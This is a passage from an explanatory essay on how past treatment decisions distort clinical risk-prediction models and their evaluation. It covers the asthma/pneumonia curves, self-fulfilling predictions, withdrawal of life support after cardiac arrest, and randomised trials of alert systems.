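Some curves reflected how staff had recorded the data. Staff had entered blood urea as zero if nobody had measured it or if they assumed it was normal, and the model gave these patients a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues inferred that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients for a similar reason, and no patient had a rate between 40 and 120 in the data, although that range includes nearly all healthy people.

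Other curves also suggested effects of treatment. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted additive models to the same pneumonia records and measured the effects that the earlier work had noticed. A history of chest pain lowered the predicted odds of death by more than 30%, compared with 20% for asthma and 18% for chronic lung disease.

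Caruana and colleagues describe how an expert who finds a suspicious curve can either delete it, so that the characteristic has no effect on the estimate, or redraw it so that the characteristic raises the risk. Neither edit requires retraining the model or changes the other curves.

But correcting a wrong curve is harder than finding it. The invented asthma patients from earlier have an estimate of 7.5% and an untreated risk of 30%. If the model's asthma term lowers the odds by 20%, deleting the term raises the estimate to only 9.2%. To reach 30%, the expert would have to redraw the term so that asthma multiplies the odds by about 4.2. The expert would have to get that number from a trial or other evidence about how such patients fare without intensive care, because the curve doesn't show it.

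Deleting the characteristic and retraining the model could be even less effective. The pneumonia records also included wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are more common in people with asthma, so a retrained model could learn part of the same pattern from those two characteristics.

A good edit can also make a model look worse, as happened with the second child welfare model. If hospitals keep giving asthma patients intensive care, the edited model will seem to overestimate their risk fourfold, and a hospital that compares the model's predictions with outcomes might undo the edit.

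### Jumps at round numbers

Doctors often start a treatment when a test result reaches a round number, which can cause a sudden change in a risk curve. Suppose the untreated risk of death rises steadily with some blood test and is 20% at a reading of 40. Doctors treat everyone at 40 or above, and the treatment halves the risk. The risk then drops from almost 20% just below 40 to about 10% just above it. The body is unlikely to change so suddenly at exactly 40, so the drop probably marks the point where doctors start treatment.

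Lengerich and colleagues developed two statistical tests to search for such marks. The first looks for jumps. It replaces a small section of the curve with a straight line and compares how well the two versions fit the recorded deaths:

*T = log-likelihood with the jump − log-likelihood with the straight line*

A large *T* is evidence that the jump is real. The second test flags places where a rising curve starts to fall, so that sicker patients appear safer. It does not flag curves that dip in the middle, because the low point is usually the healthy range.

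They applied the method to three sets of intensive care records from one Boston hospital, which together span about three decades. Sodium in the blood is normally between 135 and 145 units. The risk of death rose as sodium went above 145, as expected, but began to fall at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the most recent records, which cover 76,540 hospital stays, doctors gave more water and electrolyte replacement from about the sodium level at which the risk began to fall.

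Creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, showed a similar pattern. The risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels, between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre, and fell sharply above that. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6. The researchers suggest that patients with moderately raised levels might benefit from wider use of this treatment.

The treatment records make this explanation more convincing than the corresponding one for asthma, where nobody could check what care the patients had received, but they don't prove it. For example, patients with very high creatinine may include people on long-term dialysis, whose high readings are less alarming than a sudden rise. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent jumps may come from having few patients in that range, and that showing what caused a pattern would require prospective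 studies.

Some patterns weakened over the years. In the oldest records, the risk of death rose steeply as blood urea went from 20 to 35, but it rose much less in later ones. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also became smoother. Lengerich and colleagues see this as a sign of better care, and expect risk curves to become smoother still as doctors tailor treatment to each patient.

That would be good for patients, but it would make distortions harder to find by reading curves. When doctors decide case by case, past treatment still lowers the estimates, but the curves no longer show it as a jump at a round number.

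### Distortions that look plausible

Experts who inspect a model are most likely to notice a misleading pattern when it contradicts what they already believe. The asthma pattern stood out because doctors know asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. Whether past treatment produces such a contradiction depends on how many patients received that treatment.

Suppose that patients who are breathing fast have an untreated risk of 30%, and that treatment lowers it by 20 percentage points. For all other patients, the risk under current care is 11%. (These figures are invented.)

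| Share of fast-breathing patients treated | Their risk under current care | Compared with other patients (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | Much higher |
| 50% | 20% | Higher |
| 80% | 14% | Slightly higher |
| 95% | 11% | The same |
| 100% | 10% | Lower |

The last two rows would puzzle an expert who knows that fast breathing is a bad sign. The 80% row probably would not, because the estimated risk is still higher than other patients', as the expert would expect. But past treatment has lowered the estimate in that row from 30% to 14%. A hospital that admits patients with an estimated risk above 15% would send these patients home, and 30 in 100 of them would die.

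To catch this, the expert would need to know how much fast breathing should raise the risk. Doctors usually have a good idea of the direction of an effect, but are less likely to know its size after accounting for 45 other characteristics.

An expert can also distrust a pattern that is correct. An unexpected fall in risk may reflect biology that nobody yet understands, and in that case redrawing the curve to fit accepted knowledge would make the estimates worse.

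### Reviewing the model and correcting one estimate

Most successes of readable models have come from people reviewing a whole model, not from doctors correcting the estimate for one patient. Reviewers have time to look at every curve. They can ask specialists how hospitals treat certain patients, compare the curves with treatment records as Lengerich and colleagues did, and delay introducing the model if they are unsatisfied.

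Inspecting a model's workings can also reveal problems that no single case would. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large set of records. Inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. This predictor works only as long as staff and families call priests at the same stage of illness. A doctor who saw a high estimate for one dying patient would have had no reason to question it.

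In the earlier example of two groups with the same 7.5% estimate, reviewers with access to admission records could find that doctors had admitted 10% of one group and 90% of the other. They could then look for evidence on how well admission works, and warn users about the second group or withhold its estimates. A doctor who sees only one patient's estimate can't do any of this.

Experts can review 56 terms with effort, but nobody could check curves for the hundreds of items in the Allegheny County data with the same care. Many models also combine characteristics in ways that separate curves cannot represent, so experts may have nothing simple to read.

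An additive model can show a doctor how much each characteristic raised or lowered a patient's estimate. This seems more useful than a heatmap, because a doctor who sees that a history of chest pain lowered the estimated risk can check that specific effect against medical knowledge. But none of these experiments tested whether doctors would do so, and the results for other kinds of explanation are discouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which an AI prediction raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

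Explanations can also mislead. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause, and cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. A doctor who reads that chest pain lowered the estimate might come up with a reason why chest pain would be protective.

The call workers in Allegheny County received a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, since workers could have seen the false zeros. But they also think workers might have trusted the displayed summary and stopped consulting the original records, which had allowed them to make good decisions despite the wrong scores.

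## Can experts learn from results once they act on the estimates?

An expert who can't recognise a distorted estimate in advance may also miss the error when comparing predictions with what happened to patients. A prognosis can change a patient's treatment, and therefore the outcome used to judge the prognosis. Weather forecasts don't have this problem, because predicting rain doesn't make it fall. A *self-fulfilling prediction* changes treatment in a way that makes the predicted outcome more likely.

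The radiotherapy example from the first section shows how misleading the later results can be. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version, in which a medical centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre keeps the treatment for patients with the best predicted six-month survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy.

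Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and the centre used to treat them all (the figures are invented).

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Before the change, 120 patients survived and 80 died, which makes 9,600 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. In 3,500 of these pairs (70 × 50), the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 4,600, both had the same kind of tumour, and these ties count as half. The AUC was therefore (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or about 0.60. After the change, 100 patients survived and 100 died, and the same calculation gives (4,900 + 2,100) / 10,000, or 0.70. The model seems to have improved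 even though 20 more patients died, because withholding radiotherapy widened the gap in survival between the two tumour groups.

The centre had given everyone radiotherapy, so 70% and 50% were the correct survival rates with it, and past treatment had not distorted them. The doctors went wrong because they didn't know the survival rates without radiotherapy.

Calibration is a better warning sign than the AUC here. The model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 30% did. But a doctor could easily conclude that the prediction was simply too high, and feel more confident about withholding treatment from these patients.

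### When a harmful model keeps a good AUC

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a whole class of models can behave this way. In their setting, doctors used to treat everyone or no one. Now they treat a patient only if the model's predicted probability is above a threshold. The model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, such as whether a tumour is growing fast, and the new rule treats one of the two resulting groups and not the other. The mix of patients stays the same. They then define two terms:

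- A model is *harmful* if a group of patients does worse under the new rule than under the old policy.
- A model is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.

The second definition is based on how well the model ranks patients, so it also covers some models that help. For example, if nobody had received radiotherapy before and the centre began giving it to patients with slow-growing tumours, any benefit would raise the AUC.

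The paper's first main proposition is that if a treatment helps both groups and doctors give it to the group with the better outlook, the model is always self-fulfilling. If they give it to the group with the worse outlook, the AUC always falls. The second proposition is that a model does harm only if the treatment rule takes away a treatment that was helping a group, or gives a group a treatment that hurts it. Neither proposition depends on the model's accuracy on the original data, so a high AUC before deployment doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

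Together these results give eight cases:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | Whose treatment changes | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better outlook | Everyone | Worse-outlook group loses it | Harm | Benefit |
| Better outlook | No one | Better-outlook group gains it | Benefit | Harm |
| Worse outlook | Everyone | Better-outlook group loses it | Benefit | Harm |
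| Worse outlook | No one | Worse-outlook group gains it | Harm | Benefit |

In the radiotherapy example (the first row), treatment changed only for the patients with fast-growing tumours, so a wider gap between the groups must mean that those patients got worse.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations and found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. In some of these cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

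Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a separate theorem about calibration. If a model is well calibrated on the old data and still well calibrated after deployment, each group's outcome rate has not changed, because the same estimate is still correct. So for each group, either the treatment didn't change or the change made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions.

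This conclusion is less secure when experts use their own judgement. Suppose 100 patients each have an estimated 20% risk of death. After seeing this estimate, doctors stop a useful treatment for half of them, which causes five extra deaths, and start it for the other half, which prevents five. Twenty patients still die, so the model is still calibrated, even though the decisions changed the outcome for ten people. The theorem excludes this case because its rule treats everyone with the same estimate alike.

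The other assumptions are also restrictive. Real models use many characteristics, and hospitals have rarely treated every patient or none. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to future work. They suggest using the table only to check whether a model already in use may have done harm, and prefer a trial that gives the model to some caregivers and not others (the next section covers these trials). Still, a single example is enough to prove that a model can have a good AUC after deployment and do harm.

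### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

The last row of the table includes models that help patients but whose predictions appear to get less accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure never drops, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

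In an invented example, 100 patients have a 40% risk of low blood pressure and another 100 have a 10% risk. Without warnings, 50 of the 200 develop it, and the AUC is 0.70. If treatment after a warning cuts the first group's risk to 15%, 25 patients develop it, but the AUC falls to 0.56 and the model seems to overestimate the first group's risk by 25 percentage points. A hospital that judged models by their AUC after deployment would keep the radiotherapy model and withdraw this one.

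Clinicians might also stop trusting the warnings. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how consistently staff follow a model's recommendations, because a drop in accuracy when staff follow them closely can be a sign of success. It doesn't prove success, because the records would look the same if the first group's risk had been 15% all along and staff had responded to every warning.

### Retraining on the results

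Developers often update a model with recent data, and the new version's predictions can then reflect the old version's effect on treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, the heart and lung machine from the second section. A hypothetical hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital stops offering them ECMO and they die. When developers retrain the model on records from 2020 to 2025, its prediction for such patients falls to 0%.

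Nobody would then notice if ECMO improved enough to save some of these patients, because none of them would receive it.

The same would happen to the radiotherapy model. After retraining, it would predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. This prediction would be correct as long as doctors withheld radiotherapy, and it would make the treatment look even less worthwhile.

Retraining a model after its warnings have worked causes the opposite problem. The new sepsis model would estimate a 15% risk for the high-risk patients, and staff might stop giving them early treatment. If they did, the risk would return to 40%. This is the asthma problem again, except that the earlier model prompted the treatment that lowered the estimate.

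These loops don't necessarily reach an extreme. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation of online recommendations in which each decision shifted the chance of the outcome by 20%. The model started out unbiased, but its errors grew over about 10,000 steps of repeated retraining. They then levelled off, with predictions around 0.2 too high for one group and around 0.2 too low for the other. In the medical examples, the limit is the survival rate without treatment, which is 30% for fast-growing tumours but may be close to zero for patients who need ECMO.

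### What an expert's discretion changes

In the example so far, doctors have always followed the model. If they instead withheld radiotherapy from only half of the patients with fast-growing tumours, chosen without regard to their prospects, 40% of all patients with such tumours would survive. Overall survival would be 55%, so the harm would be half as large. A retrained model would predict 40% survival for this group instead of 30%. That estimate would stay at 40% if doctors kept treating half the group, but would fall towards 30% if more doctors withheld treatment because of the lower estimate.

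Doctors who overrode the model would also produce useful evidence. Half of the patients they treated would survive, compared with 30% of untreated patients, so a comparison could show that radiotherapy helped. The comparison would be less reliable if doctors had treated only the fittest patients, but there would still be some treated patients whose outcomes could show that the estimate was wrong.

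When everyone follows the model, this evidence disappears. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulates a system that raises an alarm when a model's accuracy declines, using data from patients who received only standard care. Simulated clinicians with no trust in the model made treatment decisions unrelated to its predictions, while those with too much trust gave the extra treatment to nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it. When accuracy declined mainly for high-risk patients, greater trust substantially delayed the alarm because few of those patients remained in the monitored group. In another scenario, trust made little difference and may even have led to an earlier alarm.

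Letting experts overrule the model helps only if they sometimes disagree with it. A doctor who already thinks fast-growing tumours are hopeless will withhold radiotherapy with or without a prediction. If all the doctors think so, none will overrule the model, and every death will seem to confirm both the model and their own judgement.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) explains how doctors can come to share such a belief. Clinicians develop expertise by adjusting their judgement to results. If they withdraw life support because they expect a patient to do badly, the patient's death appears to prove them right. The next generation of doctors learns from the same deaths, and so does any model trained on the records.

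### Withdrawal of life support after brain injury

Many patients resuscitated after their heart stops remain in a coma because their brain went without oxygen. Doctors use examinations, brain scans and other tests to predict whether these patients will recover. If the outlook is poor, the doctors and family may decide to withdraw life support. Most deaths from brain injury in these patients follow such a decision, according to the American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025), a guideline on care after cardiac arrest. Withdrawal is also common after other brain injuries. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* cites a study of severe head injury in which withdrawal preceded 70% of deaths, with a range of 45% to 87%.

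Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, distinguish two kinds of self-fulfilling prediction in these cases. A prediction is *transformative* if it changes the outcome of a patient who would have recovered with continued treatment, and *operative* if the outcome would have been poor anyway and the prediction determines only how the patient dies. Since the patient dies either way, nobody can tell which kind of prediction was made, so even the correct predictions provide no evidence that the test works.

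Doctors can easily see when a prediction was too optimistic. They continue treatment when they expect a good recovery, so they find out they were wrong if the patient never wakes. Doctors can therefore learn from experience that they are too optimistic, but rarely that they are too pessimistic.

Hidden errors in an established test can make a better new test look wrong. Suppose the established test predicts a poor outcome for 100 patients, five of whom would recover if treatment continued. Doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, and all of them die. If a new test had correctly predicted recovery for those five, researchers would count all five predictions as wrong. Keeping the new test's results from the treating doctors doesn't prevent this, because the doctors are still acting on the old test. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported that the treating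 doctors did not know the results of the test under study.

Doctors could check their predictions by continuing treatment for everyone and seeing who recovers, but some patients would then survive in a condition that they and their families had wanted to avoid. Mertens and colleagues argue that good care may therefore require acting on a prediction even though this makes the prediction impossible to check.

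### How many of these patients could have recovered?

Elmer and colleagues studied 2,391 patients treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022 who were in a coma after cardiac arrest. Of these, 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome, such as brain death. The other 1,431 either died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest when doctors may have held back some treatment. Nobody could observe what would have happened to these 1,431 patients if life support had continued, so three or four specialists from an international group of 38 reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital.

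| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it was this high | Every expert thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (64%) | 227 patients |
| 5% or more | 443 patients (31%) | 70 patients |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14%) | 18 patients |

The 64% figure includes every patient to whom even one expert gave at least a 1% chance. The median estimate was below 1%, so the experts evidently thought most of these patients would have died or never woken whatever doctors did. Perhaps more worrying is that in nearly half of the cases, the experts who reviewed the same patient disagreed about whether the chance reached 1%.

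The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts which they were, and no expert put any of these patients' chances of recovery at 25% or less. This is only mildly reassuring, since the case files ran up to discharge and probably included signs of recovery. Nobody can check the estimates for the patients who died, and the experts had learned from the same kind of incomplete feedback. Experts who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than the others, perhaps because they shared its habits, although they also knew its care better.

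A study using a different method also suggests that some predictions were too pessimistic. *Neurological Outcome Beyond the ICU in Patients with Severe Acute Brain Injury* describes how the study matched head-injury patients who died after withdrawal with similar patients whose treatment continued. It suggested that a substantial proportion of those who died might have survived and been partly independent a year later, though unrecorded differences between the patients may explain part of this result.

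### What current guidance can and cannot fix

The American Heart Association acknowledges that self-fulfilling predictions have affected many of the studies behind these tests. It recommends combining the results of several tests, no sooner than 72 hours after the patient's temperature is normal and sedatives have stopped. If the results conflict, doctors can continue treatment and test again. Resuscitation Council UK considers a poor outcome likely only if a patient is still unconscious at least 72 hours after resuscitation and has two or more specified warning signs, such as absent pupil and corneal reflexes or a severely abnormal recording of brain activity. It also advises doctors to assess prognosis separately from discussions about withdrawing treatment, which should take account of the patient's wishes and other illnesses.

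Waiting prevents some errors, because sedatives can make a patient seem worse and some patients wake late. In Elmer and colleagues' records, a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake. Yet half of the withdrawals of life support for a poor neurological outlook happened within about 76 hours of the cardiac arrest. Those records end in 2022, but the American Heart Association reports that early withdrawal is still frequent.

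The evidence for the European criteria, on which the British guidance draws, is more encouraging. According to *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, several studies in Europe and Asia found that almost no patients who met the criteria recovered. How strongly this supports the criteria depends on whether doctors in those studies continued treatment. Elmer and colleagues note that some research comes from places where law or custom rules out withdrawing treatment, so researchers can see when a prediction was wrong. Even there, doctors who expect a poor outcome may treat the patient less intensively.

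Some trials are designed to limit the problem. Under the protocol for one, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, doctors may not use a presumed poor outcome as a reason to withdraw life support until after a formal assessment at 72 hours. An outside physician, who doesn't know which treatment the patient received, makes the prognosis but gives no advice about withdrawal.

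Taran, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment on outcomes*, found that only 17 of 69 brain-injury trials reported how often doctors withdrew life support. They also simulated trials in which doctors withdrew life support from some patients who would have recovered. In a median of 22% of the simulated trials, these mistakes changed whether the result was statistically significant. When doctors didn't know who had received the treatment under study, effective treatments looked less effective than they were. An expert who looks to trials for evidence against a pessimistic estimate may therefore be relying on results that are also too pessimistic.

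### Models trained on these deaths

New models are still trained on such records. Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, predicted hospital deaths among intensive care patients with strokes, head injuries and other neurological conditions. Their model had an AUC of 0.80 in 5,236 patients from a second database. But neither database reliably recorded withdrawal of life support, so the researchers could not separate deaths that followed it from deaths despite full treatment.

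About 70 of every 100 patients whom the model classified as high-risk survived. Cheng and colleagues say this rules out using the model alone to decide whether to withdraw treatment. They are right, but a higher death rate among these patients would not make such use safe. If doctors had withdrawn life support from 20 of those 70 survivors, the death rate would have risen from about 30% to about 50%, and the model would have seemed more trustworthy.

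*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. This would stop a model from counting every death after treatment was withdrawn as proof that the patient could not recover. However, the remaining patients are mostly those whom doctors considered worth treating, so a model that relied on them would probably be too optimistic about the rest. The most informative patients are those who received full treatment despite a poor prediction, and they become rarer as doctors follow the predictions more closely.

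## What have trials found when experts are given these estimates?

A model can look more accurate while doing harm or less accurate while helping, so comparing its predictions with later outcomes can't settle whether experts should use it. A trial instead compares the outcomes of people whose experts had the model with those of people whose experts did not. Suppose researchers randomly assigned cancer centres to receive the radiotherapy model from the previous section or go without it. About 50% of patients would survive in the centres with the model and 60% in the others. The researchers would see the harm whatever happened to the AUC, and they wouldn't need to know anyone's untreated risk or how earlier doctors had chosen whom to treat.

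Researchers need to assign the model at random because hospitals change in other ways too. In *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, Perry (2026) reports on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals where software alerted emergency teams to patients who were getting worse. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, a 24% reduction in the odds of death. Adjusting for the patients' risk lowered that reduction to 18%, so differences between the patients probably explain some of the improvement. Adjustment can only account for recorded differences, and it can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of other improvements in care over the same period.

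### Randomising patients or randomising experts

An expert who sees estimates for some people may start to decide differently about everyone else, whereas in a drug trial one patient's tablets rarely affect another patient.

In the first section's invented example, 20% of asthma patients die if sent home and 5% die in intensive care. Doctors without a model send 90% of them to intensive care, and 6.5% of all the patients die. If doctors who see the model's low estimates send half of the patients home, 12.5% die. If the same doctors also treat the comparison group, they may come to think of asthma as harmless and send home 30% of those patients too, so that 9.5% of that group die. The trial would then show an increase in deaths of 3 percentage points, when the true increase is 6. Randomising doctors, wards or hospitals avoids this, as long as the doctors in the comparison group never see the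 model.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe a different way for one case to affect the next. They suggest that judges like to treat all their cases in the same way, so a judge who sees a risk score in only some cases may largely ignore it. Let *J* be the chance that a judge follows the score's recommendation when it conflicts with the judge's own view. In their simplest model,

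*J = b + a × (share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a score)*

Suppose, using invented figures, that *b* is 0.2, *a* is 0.4, and the recommendations would detain people 30 percentage points more often than the judge would. In a trial that shows the score in a random half of each judge's cases, *J* settles at 0.4, and the score appears to raise detention by 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. If the trial instead randomises by judge, so that some judges see the score in every case and others in none, *J* is 0.6 for the judges who see it, and the effect is 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. A court that adopted the score for all cases would get the 18-point effect, which the trial randomised by case would have underestimated.

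A trial that shows the score in half of the cases can also overestimate its effect under full use, because judges who can act on only a limited number of high-risk predictions may pay less attention to them as they accumulate.

Raji and Liu's main example is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that judges use when deciding whether to release people before trial. Past decisions complicate any such score, because a person in jail has no chance to commit the new offence the score is meant to predict. A single judge took part and saw the score only in even-numbered cases. The team that ran the trial found no significant evidence that seeing it in one case affected other cases.

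Raji and Liu argue that the team's test couldn't have detected the effect they describe. The test reshuffled the order in which the judge saw scores but kept the share of cases with a score at about half, and in Raji and Liu's model only the share matters. When they used the Wisconsin data to simulate several judges, changing the number of cases with scores that each judge received altered the estimated effect up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These results depend on their assumptions about how judges behave, so they show that the design could matter a great deal, but not that it did in Wisconsin.

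Randomising experts also has drawbacks. Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so 100 patients on one ward provide less information than 100 patients on different wards. Balcarcel and colleagues favour trials that randomise units, hospitals or teams, but warn that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A hospital with different patients or habits may also get different results. Raji and Liu borrow a compromise from economics, which is to randomise twice. Researchers first randomly set the share of cases in which each expert will see the score, then randomly choose those cases. This lets them estimate how the effect changes with how often experts see the score.

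### Warnings that prompt more care

The largest recent trial tested CONCERN, a system that warns when a hospital patient's condition may be getting worse. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the model uses nurses' records to measure how often and at what times they check each patient, and gives the whole care team a new risk score every hour.

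The researchers randomised hospital units. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that the year-long trial covered 60,893 hospital stays in 74 units across two health systems. The risk of death was 35.6% lower in the units with the tool, and stays were 11.2% shorter.

That is a very large effect for a score on a screen, and the number of stays makes the result look more certain than it is. The usual correction for randomising groups is

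*effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

where *n* is the number of patients, *m* is the average number per group and *r* is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. CONCERN had about 823 stays per unit. If *r* were only 0.01 (an invented figure), the trial would be about as informative as one that randomised 6,600 patients individually. That is still a big trial, but I would want to see the result repeated in other health systems before relying on a figure as high as 35.6%.

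Past care affects CONCERN's scores through its inputs as well as through the outcomes it was trained on. When a worried nurse checks a patient more often, the score rises, and a doctor elsewhere in the hospital may learn of the concern for the first time. CONCERN may therefore work mainly by passing one expert's judgement to another, which doesn't require anyone to correct for past treatment.

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a model that uses electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, to predict death. The trial took place in Taiwan and included 15,965 patients and 39 physicians. Physicians in the alert group received a warning when a patient's score was above a set threshold, as it was for roughly one in ten patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group had died,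 compared with 4.3% of the others. The hazard ratio was 0.83, meaning that the death rate was 17% lower in the alert group. The 95% confidence interval was 0.70 to 0.99, so the true reduction could plausibly be as large as 30% or as small as 1%.

Most of the difference was among patients with high scores, where the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). Those in the alert group received more intensive care than similar patients in the comparison group. Heart problems killed 0.2% of them, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group, but these percentages probably represent only one or two deaths and about twenty, respectively. The researchers don't know exactly how the alerts saved lives. High scores also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis, so a physician who received an alert still had to find out what was wrong.

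The model learned from patients whom doctors had treated. If an alarming heart tracing had usually led to prompt and effective treatment, the model may have scored similar patients too low to trigger an alert. But these patients would still have received their usual care. The alerts could only prompt physicians to do more, so the trial provides good evidence for acting on high estimates but very little evidence on whether to trust low ones.

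*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, notes that this trial randomized individual patients rather than physicians. If physicians learned from the alerts to read every tracing more carefully, the comparison group would have benefited too, and the trial would have underestimated the benefit of the alerts. However, the trial would have overestimated the benefit if flagged patients took intensive care beds that comparison patients would otherwise have had.

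Alerts don't always change what happens to patients. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) describes an earlier trial with 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital. When a computer's warnings were sent to the hospital's rapid response team, 17.8% of patients moved to intensive care, compared with 18.2% when the warnings were hidden.

The number of transfers to intensive care is hard to interpret. More transfers could mean that staff acted on the warnings, and fewer could mean that they treated patients early enough to avoid a transfer. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the CONCERN trial's protocol, counts unplanned transfers among the bad outcomes the system should reduce, but in the Taiwan trial extra intensive care was a likely reason for the benefit. Deaths are therefore a safer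 basis for comparing such trials.

### Choosing who comes first

In other trials, experts used the estimates to share out something scarce, so more for one person meant less, or later, for another.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied two Swedish ambulance centres at times when several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. In a random half of these situations, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest risk score. The dispatcher then discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls, and could send the ambulance to someone else.

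The score combines predictions of four outcomes: an abnormal first assessment by the ambulance crew, a drive to hospital with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and either admission to hospital or death. Several of these are staff decisions. Here past treatment raises the estimate instead of lowering it, because the kinds of patients crews tended to treat count as high-risk whether or not they needed it. The crew's first assessment carries half the weight, which limits the problem.

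The researchers judged the decisions by a standard early warning score based on each patient's first vital signs, which the crew's treatment could not yet have affected. They counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient with the worst score, or if the scores were tied. Dispatchers were right in 68.3% of the situations with the model and 62.5% of those without it, an odds ratio of 1.28 (1.00 to 1.63). The researchers had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because one researcher needed to include the study in a doctoral thesis.

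This is weak but encouraging evidence that the dispatchers made better choices, though it doesn't show that anyone lived longer. Crews also reached the second patient later, so if that patient got worse while waiting, a sensible choice could look wrong. This could happen with or without the model.

The same dispatchers worked with and without the score, so the researchers planned to check whether decisions in the comparison group improved over time, which would suggest that dispatchers were learning from the model. The researchers also expected some dispatchers to repeat a request in the hope of seeing a score, so the software gave repeated requests for the same patients the same assignment.

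### The child protection trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a similar trial in child protection, with a longer follow-up. In a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. For a random set of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. Teams could choose whether to use the score, and they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

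The model predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home within two years. A score of 1 means the chance of removal is below 0.5%, and a score of 20 means it is 48%. The developers trained the model on about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014. Past decisions could have distorted its predictions in either direction. Help that kept a family together would make similar families look safe, while close attention from the agency could lead to more removals and make similar families look dangerous.

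The researchers therefore measured harm from hospital records, which the agency doesn't control. They combined six kinds of hospital visit into a single index, and it was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score (*p* = 0.046). The individual results were:

| Kind of hospital visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
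| Emergency or urgent | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

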